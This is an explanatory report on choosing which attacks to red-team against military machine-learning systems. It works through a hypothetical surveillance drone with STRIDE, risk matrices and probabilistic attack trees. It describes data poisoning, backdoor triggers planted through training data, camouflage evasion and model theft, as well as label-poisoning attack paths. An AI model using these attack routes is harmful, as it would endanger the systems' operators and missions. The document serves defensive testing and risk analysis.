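# Threat modeling and likelihood-consequence scoring for choosing which attacks on military machine-learning systems to test

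## The problem of choosing which attacks to test

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to learn how it fails before an enemy finds out. A military system that uses machine learning (software that derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them) gives a red team more to attack than ordinary software does. Besides the code and the network, the team can attack the training examples, their labels, the trained model and the scenes in front of the sensors. No team has time to try every attack, so someone has to choose which ones to test, often long before testing begins.

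The methods for choosing which attacks to test come mostly from computer security and safety engineering. A threat model is a structured account of who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and what they could target. Severity scores put a number on how serious a weakness is. Risk matrices grade each attack by likelihood and consequence. These methods carry over imperfectly to machine learning, mainly because nobody knows how likely most attacks are.

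### A hypothetical drone with 40 test days

One hypothetical example, with invented numbers, is a surveillance drone that watches roads. Its camera feeds a vision model that draws a box around each vehicle, and analysts on the ground act on the boxes. A prime contractor trained the model on aerial images in which a subcontractor's staff had marked every car, truck and missile launcher by hand. Every few months the contractor retrains the model on new imagery from the drone's flights. The program office can pay for 40 red-team days, each of which is one day's work by the whole team.

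*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists 15 numbered classes of attack on predictive AI, meaning models that classify or detect things rather than generate text or images. If each class takes five days to prepare, run and write up, testing all 15 takes 75 days. The forty-day budget covers only eight, and there are 6,435 ways to choose them.

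In practice, some of the 15 classes hardly apply to the drone, and others split into many separate tests. For example, an attacker could try to fool the camera with paint, netting or a printed pattern, and each could be tested from several altitudes, with and without the attacker having a copy of the model.

A bigger budget would let a test team try more attacks, but the team would still have to choose among them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. The reason is as much mathematical as financial. Testers can measure a conventional aircraft at a few speeds and altitudes and interpolate, because the physics is mostly smooth and engineers know where it isn't (near the speed of sound, for instance). A machine-learning model's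 output can change sharply after a tiny change in input, and no theory predicts where, so a good result at one test point is weak evidence about nearby points. The guidebook therefore separates average performance, which a conventional test plan may capture, from worst-case performance, which may need red-teaming in sequence, with testers using each result to decide what to try next.

### What an attacker could do at each stage

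An attacker can interfere at every stage of the machine-learning pipeline, from data collection and labeling through training and deployment to monitoring and updates.

**Collection and labeling.** Poisoning means altering training data or labels so that the trained model misbehaves. On the drone, the crudest version is label flipping, in which a bribed employee of the subcontractor, or someone with that employee's password, marks trucks as empty road. Vassilev and colleagues note that degrading the whole model this way may take a large share of bad labels. The damage then tends to show up in routine accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because the attacker corrupts only the examples that matter, such as those of one type of launcher, and average accuracy barely changes. In "clean-label" attacks, the attacker alters the images and leaves the labels correct.

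An adversary can bias training data without breaking into a system, using only camouflage, concealment and deception, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force. For example, an army that knows where a drone gathers its training imagery could fill the area with decoys. An attacker who only reads the training set still learns where the model is likely to be weak.

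**Training.** Contractors often build on models and code that other people have published, and a supplier can tamper with either. The best-known result is a backdoor. In the original 2017 demonstration, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class the researchers chose. The model learned to associate the patch with that class, and afterwards it misclassified any image with the patch. On the drone, the patch might be a symbol on a truck's roof. The model still draws a box around every truck without the symbol, so ordinary testing finds nothing wrong. The attacker needs influence over the training data and, later, the ability to put the symbol in front of the camera.

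Searching for the trigger symbol is generally hopeless, and the National Academies call testing against all possible triggers intractable. They suggest that testers plant their own backdoor and check whether the system's run-time monitor detects the misbehavior. This is a sensible use of a few days, but it doesn't show whether the drone already contains someone else's backdoor.

Before deployment, the contractor also tests the trained model on a separate set of images. An attacker who tampers with those images can keep the test from covering an important situation, such as launchers under trees.

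Evasion means altering what a deployed model senses so that it makes a mistake. Researchers have done this to road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers. Vassilev and colleagues explain that object detectors like the drone's are harder to fool than simple classifiers, because the attacker's pattern has to beat many candidate boxes at different scales and keep working as distance, angle and light change. Real attackers may use simpler methods. In one case from the same taxonomy, analysts found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had flagged as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images rather than using the optimization methods common in the research literature. A red team that spends ten days perfecting a printed pattern for truck roofs may never test simpler methods, such as covering the trucks with mud or tarpaulins.

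In model theft, or model extraction, an attacker recovers a model's inner workings. Researchers usually study it on online services that an attacker can query at will. An enemy can't easily query a drone, but it can shoot one down and take the computer from the wreck. Theft alone leaves the rest of the fleet working normally, but it makes evasion easier because the enemy can test its attacks on the copy.

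How much this should worry the program is debatable. The National Academies find that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary protections. They also say that an attack devised on a more accessible model may work on the real one, which researchers call transferability. The two statements are consistent only if the enemy has no good substitute for the drone's model, but vehicle detection is a common task, so a substitute may be available.

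**Monitoring and updates.** Each retraining gives the enemy another chance to poison the model. The drone's new training data come from flights over territory where the enemy decides what is parked on the road. The National Academies treat this as an inherent trade-off, because retraining on operational data helps a program keep up with a changing environment but also brings in whatever data the adversary has contributed.

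**Ordinary intrusion** can happen at any stage. A stolen password at the subcontractor or an unpatched ground station may get an attacker further than adversarial machine-learning techniques would. The National Academies judge that conventional threats "frequently dominate" the AI-specific ones, but Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave them to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. A red team that copies its list of candidate attacks from an AI taxonomy will therefore omit what may be the biggest threat.

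### Who chooses, and when

US defense programs test a system several times. Developmental testing happens while engineers can still change the design. Operational testing puts the system in realistic conditions with typical users. Live fire testing examines, among other things, whether the system survives attack.

The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.103, 2026) governs cyber testing during development. (US defense documents of 2026 use "Department of War" for the Department of Defense.) Under the manual, a cyber working group inside each program chooses which attacks to test. The group first maps the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could get in or cause an effect, and helps identify the functions on which the mission depends. It then runs a mission-based cyber risk assessment, an analysis of how cyber attacks on the system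 would affect the mission, and uses the results to prioritize tests. The department leaves the method fairly open and offers the cyber table top, a kind of war game on paper, as one example.

Several rules limit how the group may use the result. The assessment must "inform, and not limit" future tests. Testers may not skip a component because they already know it will fail. Each test plan must account for the adversary's "most likely and most dangerous courses of action". A team can work out which courses are most dangerous from the mission and the design, but it has to know something about the adversary to judge which are most likely. The Department of War therefore also asks for intelligence on the adversary's capability, opportunity and intent.

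Under the manual, programs have to plan around a shortage of test teams, and testers may use a "white card" to skip part of an attack and start from the point that interests them. On the drone, a white card could give the red team access to the label files on day one. This would save perhaps a week of trying to get into the subcontractor's network, but the test would produce no evidence about how hard it is to get in.

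The manual covers AI only briefly, in an appendix that tells working groups to consider poisoning of training data and model parameters, altered analytics, and model extraction. Evasion by camouflage, like painting a truck's roof, fits awkwardly because it involves no access to an information system, and the Department of War defines a cyberspace threat as one that works through an information system, by means such as unauthorized access or denial of service.

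The later tests cover that gap. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), Manual 5000.101, deals specifically with AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as the drone's model does. For now, it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. Live fire testing under this manual must include data poisoning, interrogation (querying a system to extract information), evasion and extraction. A mission-based risk assessment again informs the scope, and test plans must prioritize cases that could push the system outside its expected bounds, including malicious poisoning.

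If the drone falls under these rules, one five-day test of each named technique uses 20 of the 40 days. The testers still face the hard choices of whose labels to poison, which vehicles to hide, and from what altitude. The wording can also be unhelpful. The Department of Defense glossary defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data using AI techniques, which fits an everyday data-science task better than the theft of a model.

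The same manual requires program managers to give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications. This access makes for a strong red team, probably stronger than most enemies. Anyone comparing the team's success rate with the prospects of an attacker who has no inside knowledge and can only paint trucks therefore has to adjust for the difference in access.

### Threat, vulnerability, likelihood, consequence, risk

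Neither manual sets a formula for ranking attacks, but both use the idea of risk. The terms are easy to confuse, so it helps to apply them all to one attack, in which someone at the labeling subcontractor marks missile launchers as empty road.

The **threat** is whoever or whatever might do the harm. In this example, it is a foreign intelligence service that wants launchers to move unseen and could pay a labeler to mislabel them. The Department of War's definition also covers accidents, so a tired labeler who makes the same mistake counts too.

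The **vulnerability** is the weakness that allows the harm. In this case, the labeling software accepts one person's answer and no one checks it. The Department of War defines a vulnerability as a *verified* weakness, so before the test a red team is mostly ranking suspected weaknesses. The purpose of the 40 days is to verify them.

**Likelihood** is the chance that an attack is attempted and succeeds. It depends on the chance that someone attempts the attack and on the success probability, which is the chance that the attack works if attempted. The red team can estimate the success probability by repeatedly flipping 2 percent of the launcher labels, retraining the model and counting the launchers it misses, but no experiment on the drone can measure the chance that the intelligence service attempts the attack.

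**Consequence** is the loss to the mission, or to life and property, if the attack works. For the drone, the attack first changes the model's error rates. Recall, the share of real vehicles that the model finds, might fall from 90 percent to 80, and how much harm that does depends on the mission. The National Academies point out that a surveillance mission may need high recall, while a system that picks targets may need high precision, meaning few false detections, even if that lowers recall.

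**Risk** puts these together. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as a measure of how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. Many programs grade likelihood and consequence from one to five and read the risk off a five-by-five matrix. Written as a product, it is

risk = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × consequence

Two attacks on the drone, with invented numbers, show how the ranking can depend on the first term, the probability that the enemy tries the attack. A painted roof pattern works half the time and reduces the mission's value by a tenth, because it hides one convoy. Poisoned launcher labels work one time in five and reduce it by six tenths, because they hide every launcher until the next retraining. Without the first term, the roof pattern scores 0.05 and the poisoning 0.12, so testers would start with the poisoning. The order reverses if the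 enemy is more than 2.4 times as likely to try the roof pattern. Paint is cheap and bribing a labeler is risky, so a ratio of 2.4 is plausible, as is a ratio of 20.

There is no usable record of attacks on military AI from which to work out the right factor. Dropping the attempt term doesn't solve this, because ranking attacks by the other two terms gives the same order as assuming the enemy is equally likely to try each one. That is a strong assumption about an enemy, and most people who ranked attacks this way would not realize they had made it. The problem is then how to rank attacks when likelihood, one of the two usual inputs, is unknown.

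## Listing the attacks: STRIDE and other threat models of a machine-learning pipeline

Analysts have to list attacks before they can rank them, and a red team is unlikely to test an attack that is missing from the list. A popular method for making the list is STRIDE, which Microsoft developed for ordinary software. An analyst draws a diagram of the system and asks whether any of six kinds of attack could apply to each part.

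### Drawing the pipeline

The drawing is a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves through a system. Its four kinds of element are external entities (people or things outside the system), processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases) and data flows (the arrows between them). According to *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, analysts begin with a context diagram, which shows only the system, its users and any third parties, and then break the system into parts. One round of this is often enough. Analysts also write down their security assumptions, such as whether an attacker can listen to a radio link, because these determine which threats apply.

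A diagram of the surveillance drone might have four external entities: the subcontractor's labelers, the supplier of a pretrained model, the analysts on the ground, and the road scene. The four processes would be the labeling software, the training program, the vision model on the drone, and the ground station. The four data stores would hold images, labels, test images, and finished models. Thirteen arrows might connect these elements, including one that carries new flight imagery back to the image archive for retraining.

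The analyst then draws trust boundaries, which are lines between parts of the system that should not automatically trust each other. In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, a 2025 case study of a healthcare system, Jaal and Bahsi placed these lines according to what an attacker could reach. They drew one between preparing the labeled data and training the model, because different teams may handle the two jobs. They drew none between training the model and tuning it, so they didn't look for attacks on the trained model as it passes between those steps. On the drone, separate lines would go around the subcontractor, the contractor, the ground station and the aircraft, with the road outside all of them, and leaving out a line would mean assuming that nobody inside is working for the enemy.

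### The six categories

STRIDE is an acronym for the six categories in this table, which applies them to the drone.

| Category | Data and labels | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spoofing:** posing as a legitimate user or program | An outsider logs in as a labeler | A fake server supplies the pretrained model | A fake ground station sends the drone a new model |
| **Tampering:** changing data or code illegitimately | An intruder relabels launchers as empty road | An intruder puts a backdoor in the model file | An intruder deletes boxes on their way to the analysts |
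| **Repudiation:** denying an action that nobody can prove | A bribed labeler denies mislabeling launchers | An engineer denies replacing the model | An operator denies loading the wrong model |
| **Information disclosure:** obtaining private information | A spy copies the training images | A spy copies the trained model | The enemy recovers the model from a wreck |
| **Denial of service:** making a resource unavailable | An intruder deletes the label files | An intruder ties up the training computers | The enemy jams the link to the ground |
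| **Elevation of privilege:** gaining access rights one shouldn't have | A labeler becomes an administrator | A malicious image file takes over the training computer | A maintenance account gains the right to install models |

Repudiation is easy to forget, according to Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a security tester's worked example from 2020. It matters for the drone because the contractor can't find the other images a bribed labeler touched if the labeling software keeps no record of who drew each box.

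Analysts check each type of element against only some of the STRIDE categories. In the chart that Scandariato and colleagues reproduce, external entities are open to spoofing and repudiation; data flows and data stores to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service; and processes to all six categories. The drone's diagram therefore gives 8 element-category pairs for entities, 24 for processes, 12 for data stores and 39 for data flows, a total of 83. Jaal and Bahsi use a version of the chart that also checks data stores for repudiation, which would raise the total to 87. Each pair is only a prompt and can lead to several attacks or none.

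How an analyst draws the model also affects the list. Jaal and Bahsi found earlier studies that drew it as an external entity. The chart lists only spoofing and repudiation for external entities, so nothing prompts the analyst to consider that someone might steal or alter the model. Jaal and Bahsi instead drew the store of finished models as a data store.

### Where evasion fits badly

Suppose a truck with a painted roof drives under the drone and the model draws no box around it. The enemy hasn't used someone else's login, changed a file or gained any access rights. The camera recorded the truck accurately and every program ran as its engineers intended, but the model still missed the truck.

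Analysts disagree about which STRIDE category evasion attacks belong to. They were hard to place in the Embrace The Red example, which covers a classifier for pictures of huskies and calls them spoofing in the main text and tampering in the appendix. Jaal and Bahsi, whose example is a hospital, treat evasion as tampering with the query that the hospital's central system sends to the model. That category fits an attacker on the hospital's network who alters patient data in transit. It doesn't fit an attacker who paints a truck to evade a model, because the paint changes the truck before there is any data to alter.

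The label matters little, because the categories exist to remind the analyst of possible attacks. The danger is that the analyst can easily overlook paint if the diagram begins at the camera. Drawing the road as an external entity, and the light that reaches the lens as a data flow across a trust boundary, mostly solves this. The chart then prompts the analyst to consider how someone could tamper with that flow, and paint, netting and mud are all answers. The same data flow covers decoys that the enemy parks on the road so that the contractor will train on them.

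### Threat models built for machine learning

Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI*, a 2021 conference paper, work from assets, which are the things worth protecting. For each data asset in the pipeline, they ask how it could fail and which security property the failure would violate. Each property corresponds to one STRIDE category:

- authenticity to spoofing
- integrity to tampering
- non-repudiation to repudiation
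- confidentiality to information disclosure
- availability to denial of service
- authorization to elevation of privilege

Labeled data, for example, fail when someone deletes enough items, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels. These failures violate authenticity and integrity, so the analyst looks for spoofing and tampering.

Mauri and Damiani also redefine the properties for machine learning, and two of the definitions fit the drone poorly. A model is "available" if its outputs are useful and clearly distinguishable from random noise, but a model that misses only missile launchers would meet that definition. "Authorization" means that only authorized parties can present inputs to the model, which no surveillance drone can ensure because everyone who drives along the road presents an input.

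Mauri and Damiani's case study is a system that predicts equipment failures for a European renewable energy company. Their analysis identified nine data assets and 26 asset-threat pairs. The most useful result concerned the training data. Cards attached to the sensors sign each reading, so the analyst could rule out an attacker who injects false readings. But the company adds the labels later, on its own platform, and the signatures don't stop anyone from flipping them. The drone has the same weakness, since a camera that signs its images can't protect labels that a subcontractor adds afterwards. A red team could use this result to decide what to test first. For the training data alone, Mauri and Damiani also scored spoofing and tampering with DREAD, an older severity scheme, and rated both as medium risk.

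None of the 26 pairs involves information disclosure. This may suit an energy company, but a drone program that copied the list would overlook an enemy who takes the model from a wreck. The result depends on which properties the analyst picks for each asset. (A different framework for generative AI, also called *STRIDE-AI* (2026), changes the categories themselves. In that version, tampering includes statistical contamination of the training data, and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its restrictions.)

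*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif et al., 2024) describes ThreatFinderAI, a tool that automates part of threat modeling. The user draws a diagram of the system from a library of 72 symbols for AI assets, such as data, models and people, and the tool looks up known threats to each asset in public catalogs. The Swiss defense procurement office partly funded the research.

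To test the tool, four security and data-science experts made a threat model of a healthcare data platform by hand and found 44 threats. The tool's database contained 96 threats, including all 44. Seven people with no cybersecurity background then used the tool on the same platform, and four of them found every relevant threat. But the same experts judged the results, so an attack missing from both their list and the database would not have counted as a miss. The users also had to discard the less relevant suggestions themselves.

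Jaal and Bahsi used one diagram to look for both adversarial machine-learning attacks and conventional intrusions. They found 18 threats to the machine-learning parts of their system, eight adversarial and ten conventional. A shared diagram helps an analyst see how one attack leads to another. For example, an attacker who eavesdrops on queries to the model, a conventional attack, can use them to build a copy and design an evasion attack on the copy.

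Four outside experts agreed that the threats were relevant, but three said others deserved more attention, including rogue employees, physical attacks and backdoors. Jaal and Bahsi replied that these are not specific to machine learning, but accepted that insiders and privilege escalation might deserve another look. The omission of insiders isn't surprising, because the method treats whatever stays inside a boundary as safe. This is a serious gap for the drone, since a bribed labeler is an insider.

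### The Defense Department's list

US military programs can also start from an official list. The Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) takes its threats largely from ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains ATLAS and bases it on observed attacks and red-team demonstrations.

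The DoD sorts the threats into four phases of a system's life. It lists one for design (a compromised supply chain), four for development, 23 for deployment and use, and three for monitoring.

These counts are a poor guide to which phases are most dangerous. Adding false training data, changing labels and corrupting the learning process all share one entry under development. The 23 deployment entries include steps toward an attack (training a proxy model, verifying the attack), kinds of access (to the physical environment, to the full model) and results (intellectual property theft). All three monitoring threats also appear under deployment. A red team that gave each entry equal time would spend most of that time on deployment simply because the DoD divided that phase more finely.

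The DoD matches security controls to whole phases of the pipeline, so a team can't trace a single threat to the control that should stop it. For deployment, the general remedies are configuration control, identification requirements, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. Evasion is on the list of threats, but none of these remedies, except possibly monitoring, would help against an evasion attack such as a painted roof.

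The DoD doesn't rank the threats, and it calls the tables a "reasonable starting point" rather than a complete analysis. It also recommends threat modeling as a control for models in development, so a program should still make its own list of threats.

### How much analysts miss

Few good studies have measured how complete these lists are. In the most informative one, Scandariato and colleagues had ten teams of master's students, 41 people in all, apply STRIDE to an online newspaper publishing system. Two security experts worked out which threats in Microsoft's published catalog applied and graded the teams against them. On average, a team correctly identified 21.1 threats, missed 38.7 and reported 4.9 that were wrong, which means it found only about a third of the threats that applied. The best team found 53 of 55 threats and the worst found 8 of 60.

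Teams took an average of 33 minutes to find each correct threat, not counting write-up time. At that rate, finding one threat for each of the drone's 83 pairs would take about 46 hours. But the number of correct threats a team found wasn't related to the hours it spent, so more time doesn't guarantee a better list.

The participants were students, and experienced analysts may do better. But the students had more training than is usual at Microsoft, where most practitioners reportedly get no more than two hours. The experts also counted a threat as overlooked only if it was in the catalog. Attacks on machine learning are newer and catalogs of them are less settled, so analysts studying a drone could miss attacks that no grader would know to look for.

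*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two teams of car-industry professionals who analyzed the same system, which updates a vehicle's software through a phone app. One team used ordinary STRIDE and found 12 correct threats. The other used a "risk-first" variant, in which analysts decide which assets matter most before they look for threats, and found 13, only six of which the first team had also found.

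The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many threats both teams missed, using the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the teams worked independently and every threat was equally easy to find, the total would be 12 × 13 / 6 = 26. The teams found 19 different threats between them, so about seven would remain. Neither assumption really holds, so the true number could be well above or below seven. Even so, a program that can afford two analyses should have separate teams do them and merge the lists.

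Later work hasn't filled the gap. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared going through a diagram element by element with another version of the method, but didn't count overlooked threats. None of these three studies used a machine-learning system.

### Why Shostack keeps listing apart from ranking

STRIDE lists threats but does not rank them. In the Embrace The Red example, Microsoft's free modeling tool generated 96 possible threats to the husky classifier, and the author chose nine to turn into attacks because they were the most interesting for machine learning. That is a reasonable way to choose blog topics, but a military program needs a better reason to leave the other threats untested.

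In *Focus on high priority threats(?)*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack, who wrote a well-known textbook on threat modeling, argues that analysts should first ask what can go wrong, and set priorities only when they decide what to do about it. If they look only for important threats from the start, analysts in a hurry may favor whatever comes to mind first, or stop once they have a few serious-looking items. They may also misjudge likelihood or impact without ever stating their judgment, and then never return to the threats they ignored.

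Some analysts combine the steps. *SecMLOps* (2026), for example, applies STRIDE to a pedestrian detector and records the threats and their probability and impact in one table. The best evidence against Shostack's advice comes from Tuma and colleagues, whose risk-first team found eight high-priority threats, including all four that the ordinary STRIDE team found. The comparison involved only two teams, and the risk-first team had an extra member and worked about an hour longer, so the method may not explain the difference.

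Shostack's argument is still the stronger one on likelihood. The risk-first team started with what was most worth protecting, which is a judgment about consequence. A drone program could do the same by examining the label files and the model first. Dropping attacks early because they seem unlikely is much harder to defend when nobody has data on how often enemies attempt them. If the program keeps those attacks on the list, it can at least move them up when new intelligence arrives.

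## Attack trees and the probability of an attack path

Most attacks take several steps, and an attacker can often choose between routes. An attack tree is a diagram of these steps and alternatives, which a list with one line per attack leaves out. To poison the drone's labels, for example, someone has to reach the label files, change enough labels to affect the model and get the damaged model past the contractor's checks. If analysts can estimate how likely each step is to succeed, they can calculate the probability that the whole attack succeeds.

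### How the arithmetic works

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularized the method in computer security, though engineers had long used similar diagrams to trace the causes of accidents. Its main example is a burglar who wants to open a safe. Opening the safe is the **root**, at the top of the diagram. Below the root are four ways to do this: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. The analyst keeps dividing each of these into smaller steps until reaching the **leaves**, which are simple enough to score directly.

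An **OR node** succeeds if any branch below it succeeds, as with the four ways into the safe. An **AND node** succeeds only if every branch below it does. For example, a burglar who hopes to overhear the combination has to listen to the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the numbers aloud.

Analysts can score leaves in several ways. When Schneier scores them by cost, an AND node costs the sum of its branches and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch. In his example of opening a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack becomes a $60,000 one that uses threats. Quadrupling the price of the bribe only triples the cost of opening the safe because the burglar switches methods.

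For probabilities, the rules are:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Under the OR rule, the chance of success is one minus the chance that every route fails. Both rules assume that the leaves are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another.

The OR rule also assumes that the attacker tries every route. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) distinguishes the total probability of a successful attack from the probability of the single attack most likely to succeed. In one example, a thief who wants a PIN code can steal a notebook, which works 7 percent of the time, or use a cryptographic attack. The cryptographic attack has two steps that work 95 percent and 1 percent of the time, so it succeeds just under 1 percent of the time.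 The best single attack therefore has a 7 percent chance of success, and a thief who tries both has a 7.9 percent chance. The gap is much wider in a tree with many similar routes. With ten independent routes that each work 10 percent of the time, an attacker who picks one has a 10 percent chance of success and an attacker who tries all ten has a 65 percent chance. A spy who expects to be arrested after one failure has a chance closer to 10 percent.

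### Bryant's drone

Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, applies the method to a hypothetical unmanned aircraft. Bryant, a former deputy chief information security officer of the US Air Force, estimates only the chance that an attack succeeds *given that* an adversary has decided to try it. He compares this to the probability that a missile hits an aircraft, and leaves the chance of an attempt to intelligence analysts. (Multiplying the probability of an attack by the share of mission capability lost then gives what he calls expected mission loss.)

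The hard part is finding probabilities for the leaves. Bryant prefers historical or design data where they exist. For example, he uses records of past spies to estimate a 0.002 chance that one of the drone's operators is an insider threat.

Where there are no such data, Bryant builds a simple statistical model of expert opinion. One leaf involves the 1553 bus, a data line that connects components on many military aircraft, ships and vehicles. (The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has listed direct attacks on these buses among the threats that the department defends against poorly.) In this leaf, an attacker who already controls one device on the bus tries to send malicious data to another. He asked cyber test experts how likely this is to work for every combination of five attacker goals, three levels of component robustness and three levels of maturity in the developer's security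 engineering, which made 45 questions. An earlier version with more factors needed 720, which was impractical. He then used linear regression to turn the answers into a formula that can score any component, and it gave this leaf 0.30.

Bryant cites research showing that such formulas tend to outperform the direct judgments of the experts behind them. This makes sense because people often give different answers to the same question on different days, and a formula doesn't. But a formula can't correct an error that all the experts share. If they all think avionics are harder to attack than they are, the regression will reproduce the mistake.

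Experts scored the remaining six leaves directly. For instance, they gave a 7 percent chance that an attacker could take over the ground station through SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret information, and a 1 percent chance that the attacker could get control of a device on the 1553 bus through the supply chain. Sending a false navigation message requires both that device and a successful transmission, so Bryant multiplies 0.01 by 0.45 and gets 0.0045. The 0.45 looks like a mistake, since the regression gave 0.30, and using that value would make the answer 0.003. A tree lets a reader find this kind of mistake, which a rating of "medium" would hide.

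### What the insider figure measures

The 0.002 leaf has the most data behind it, so it is a good test of the method. Bryant starts with 83 insiders who took information or other resources from the Department of Defense between 1985 and 2017. He divides that number by the military and civilian workforce, which shrank from about 3.1 million to 2.1 million, and gets roughly one in a million. He then assumes that nine in ten spies are never caught, which raises the figure to one in 100,000. For 200 operators, the probability is 0.002.

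But one in a million is an annual rate, since the 83 cases work out at about 2.6 a year in a workforce that averaged about 2.6 million. The tree doesn't give a time period, so a reader can't tell whether 0.002 covers one mission, one year or the life of the aircraft. If it is an annual rate and stays constant, the chance over ten years is about 2 percent. The missing period is odd because Bryant also created URAMS, a risk framework that does specify one. In URAMS, likelihood is annual and combines the chance that someone launches an attack with the chance that it succeeds, according to INCOSE's conference slides, *The Unified Risk Assessment and Measurement System (URAMS)* (2022).

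Many spies also remain active for years. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), the source of these cases, determined how long 79 of the 83 spies were active. Forty-seven were active for more than two years, including 11 for more than ten. The number of spies active on a given day is therefore higher than the number who start in a year. If the average career lasted four years, the chance that at least one of the 200 operators was an active spy would be about 0.8 percent, not 0.2 percent.

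The cases don't match the leaf very well either. Jaros and colleagues counted people who had been convicted of, or pleaded guilty to, crimes related to removing resources. Carrying documents out in a gym bag is a different act from sending false commands to an aircraft, and people willing to do one may not be willing to do the other. Twelve of the 83 people worked for federal contractors, so a count of military and civilian personnel leaves them out.

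The biggest problem is that the figure measures how often employees turn out to be spies, whether or not anyone tried to recruit them, rather than how often an attempt succeeds. Jaros and colleagues found that 47 of the 83 had volunteered and 24 had been recruited, but nobody knows how many people turned a recruiter down. An intelligence service that has decided to recruit one of 200 operators, and keeps trying, might do far better than 0.2 percent. The leaf includes part of the chance of an attempt, which Bryant meant to leave out. An intelligence analyst who later multiplied the result by the chance of an attempt would count part of that chance twice.

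### Elasticity, zeros and ranges

Once the leaves have numbers, analysts can calculate which of them matter most. Bryant uses elasticity, which measures how much the root changes when a leaf changes:

elasticity = percentage change in the root ÷ percentage change in the leaf

If cutting a leaf's probability by 10 percent cuts the root's by 4 percent, the leaf's elasticity is 0.4. In Bryant's tree, the calculation points to hardening the ground station against attacks over SIPRNet, but it doesn't include the cost of a fix. Two leaves under the same AND node can have very different values and the same elasticity. For example, halving the 0.01 on the 1553 path reduces the product as much as halving the 0.45. The program should presumably pay for whichever reduction is cheaper.

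Elasticity is misleading for any leaf that an analyst has set to zero. Bryant sets to zero the chance that an attacker could force the aircraft's radio link into an unencrypted mode, because the designers made the aircraft accept only encrypted commands and fly home if it stops receiving them. He keeps the leaf on the diagram so that testers still consider it, and concedes that a small number might be better than zero.

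A small probability would be much better than zero here. A zero under an AND node removes the whole path from the total, and the leaf's elasticity is also zero, so sensitivity analysis will never flag it. The only evidence for the zero is the design, which the red team is supposed to check. If the true chance were 5 percent and every other step on the path were certain to succeed, this path would be about 11 times as likely to work as the attack on the 1553 bus.

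Bryant prefers to express uncertainty as a 90 percent interval, a range that the expert is 90 percent sure contains the true value. An expert might say 1 to 15 percent instead of 7 percent. Untrained people tend to make these ranges too narrow, but Bryant cites evidence that with training, about 85 percent of people learn to give 90 percent intervals that contain the true value about 90 percent of the time.

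To combine ranges, a computer simulation draws a value for each leaf from its range, calculates the root, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 90 percent of the results. *Modeling Cyber Survivability* (Bryant, 2024) gives an example with two steps, one with a range of 30 to 70 percent and the other with a range of 65 to 85 percent. The probability that both succeed has a range of 21.9 to 53.1 percent and a mean of 37.4 percent. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends would give a wider range, 19.5 to 59.5 percent. The simulation's range is narrower because two independent estimates are unlikely both to be far too high or far too low. If the same optimistic expert supplied both estimates, they are not independent, and the wider range is closer to the truth.

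### A tree for poisoned labels

The same method works for the surveillance drone and its mislabeled missile launchers, although none of the leaves Bryant discusses involves machine learning. The root of this tree is that the deployed model misses launchers because someone has falsified labels. The attacker needs access to the labels, by any of three routes, and three more conditions must then be met. All the values in the table are invented.

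| Leaf | Value | Elasticity | Where a real number could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Access (OR):* a spy bribes or coerces a labeler | 0.30 | 0.26 | **No data.** Nobody has a record of failed approaches |
| *Access (OR):* a spy steals a labeler's password | 0.40 | 0.41 | **No data on the real enemy.** Fake phishing emails can test the staff |
| *Access (OR):* a spy breaks into the label archive | 0.10 | 0.07 | **No data on the real enemy.** A red team can measure its own success |
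| *AND* the false labels make the model miss launchers | 0.80 | 1 | Experiment: flip labels, retrain and count the misses |
| *AND* the contractor's automated checks miss the false labels | 0.80 | 1 | Experiment: plant false labels and see whether the checks catch them |
| *AND* the test before deployment misses the damage | 0.50 | 1 | Experiment: put a poisoned model through the test |

The chance of access is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9), or 0.622. Multiplying by 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 gives 0.199, which is the one-in-five chance this attack had in the opening example. If the spy tries only the best route, the stolen password, the chance drops to 0.128.

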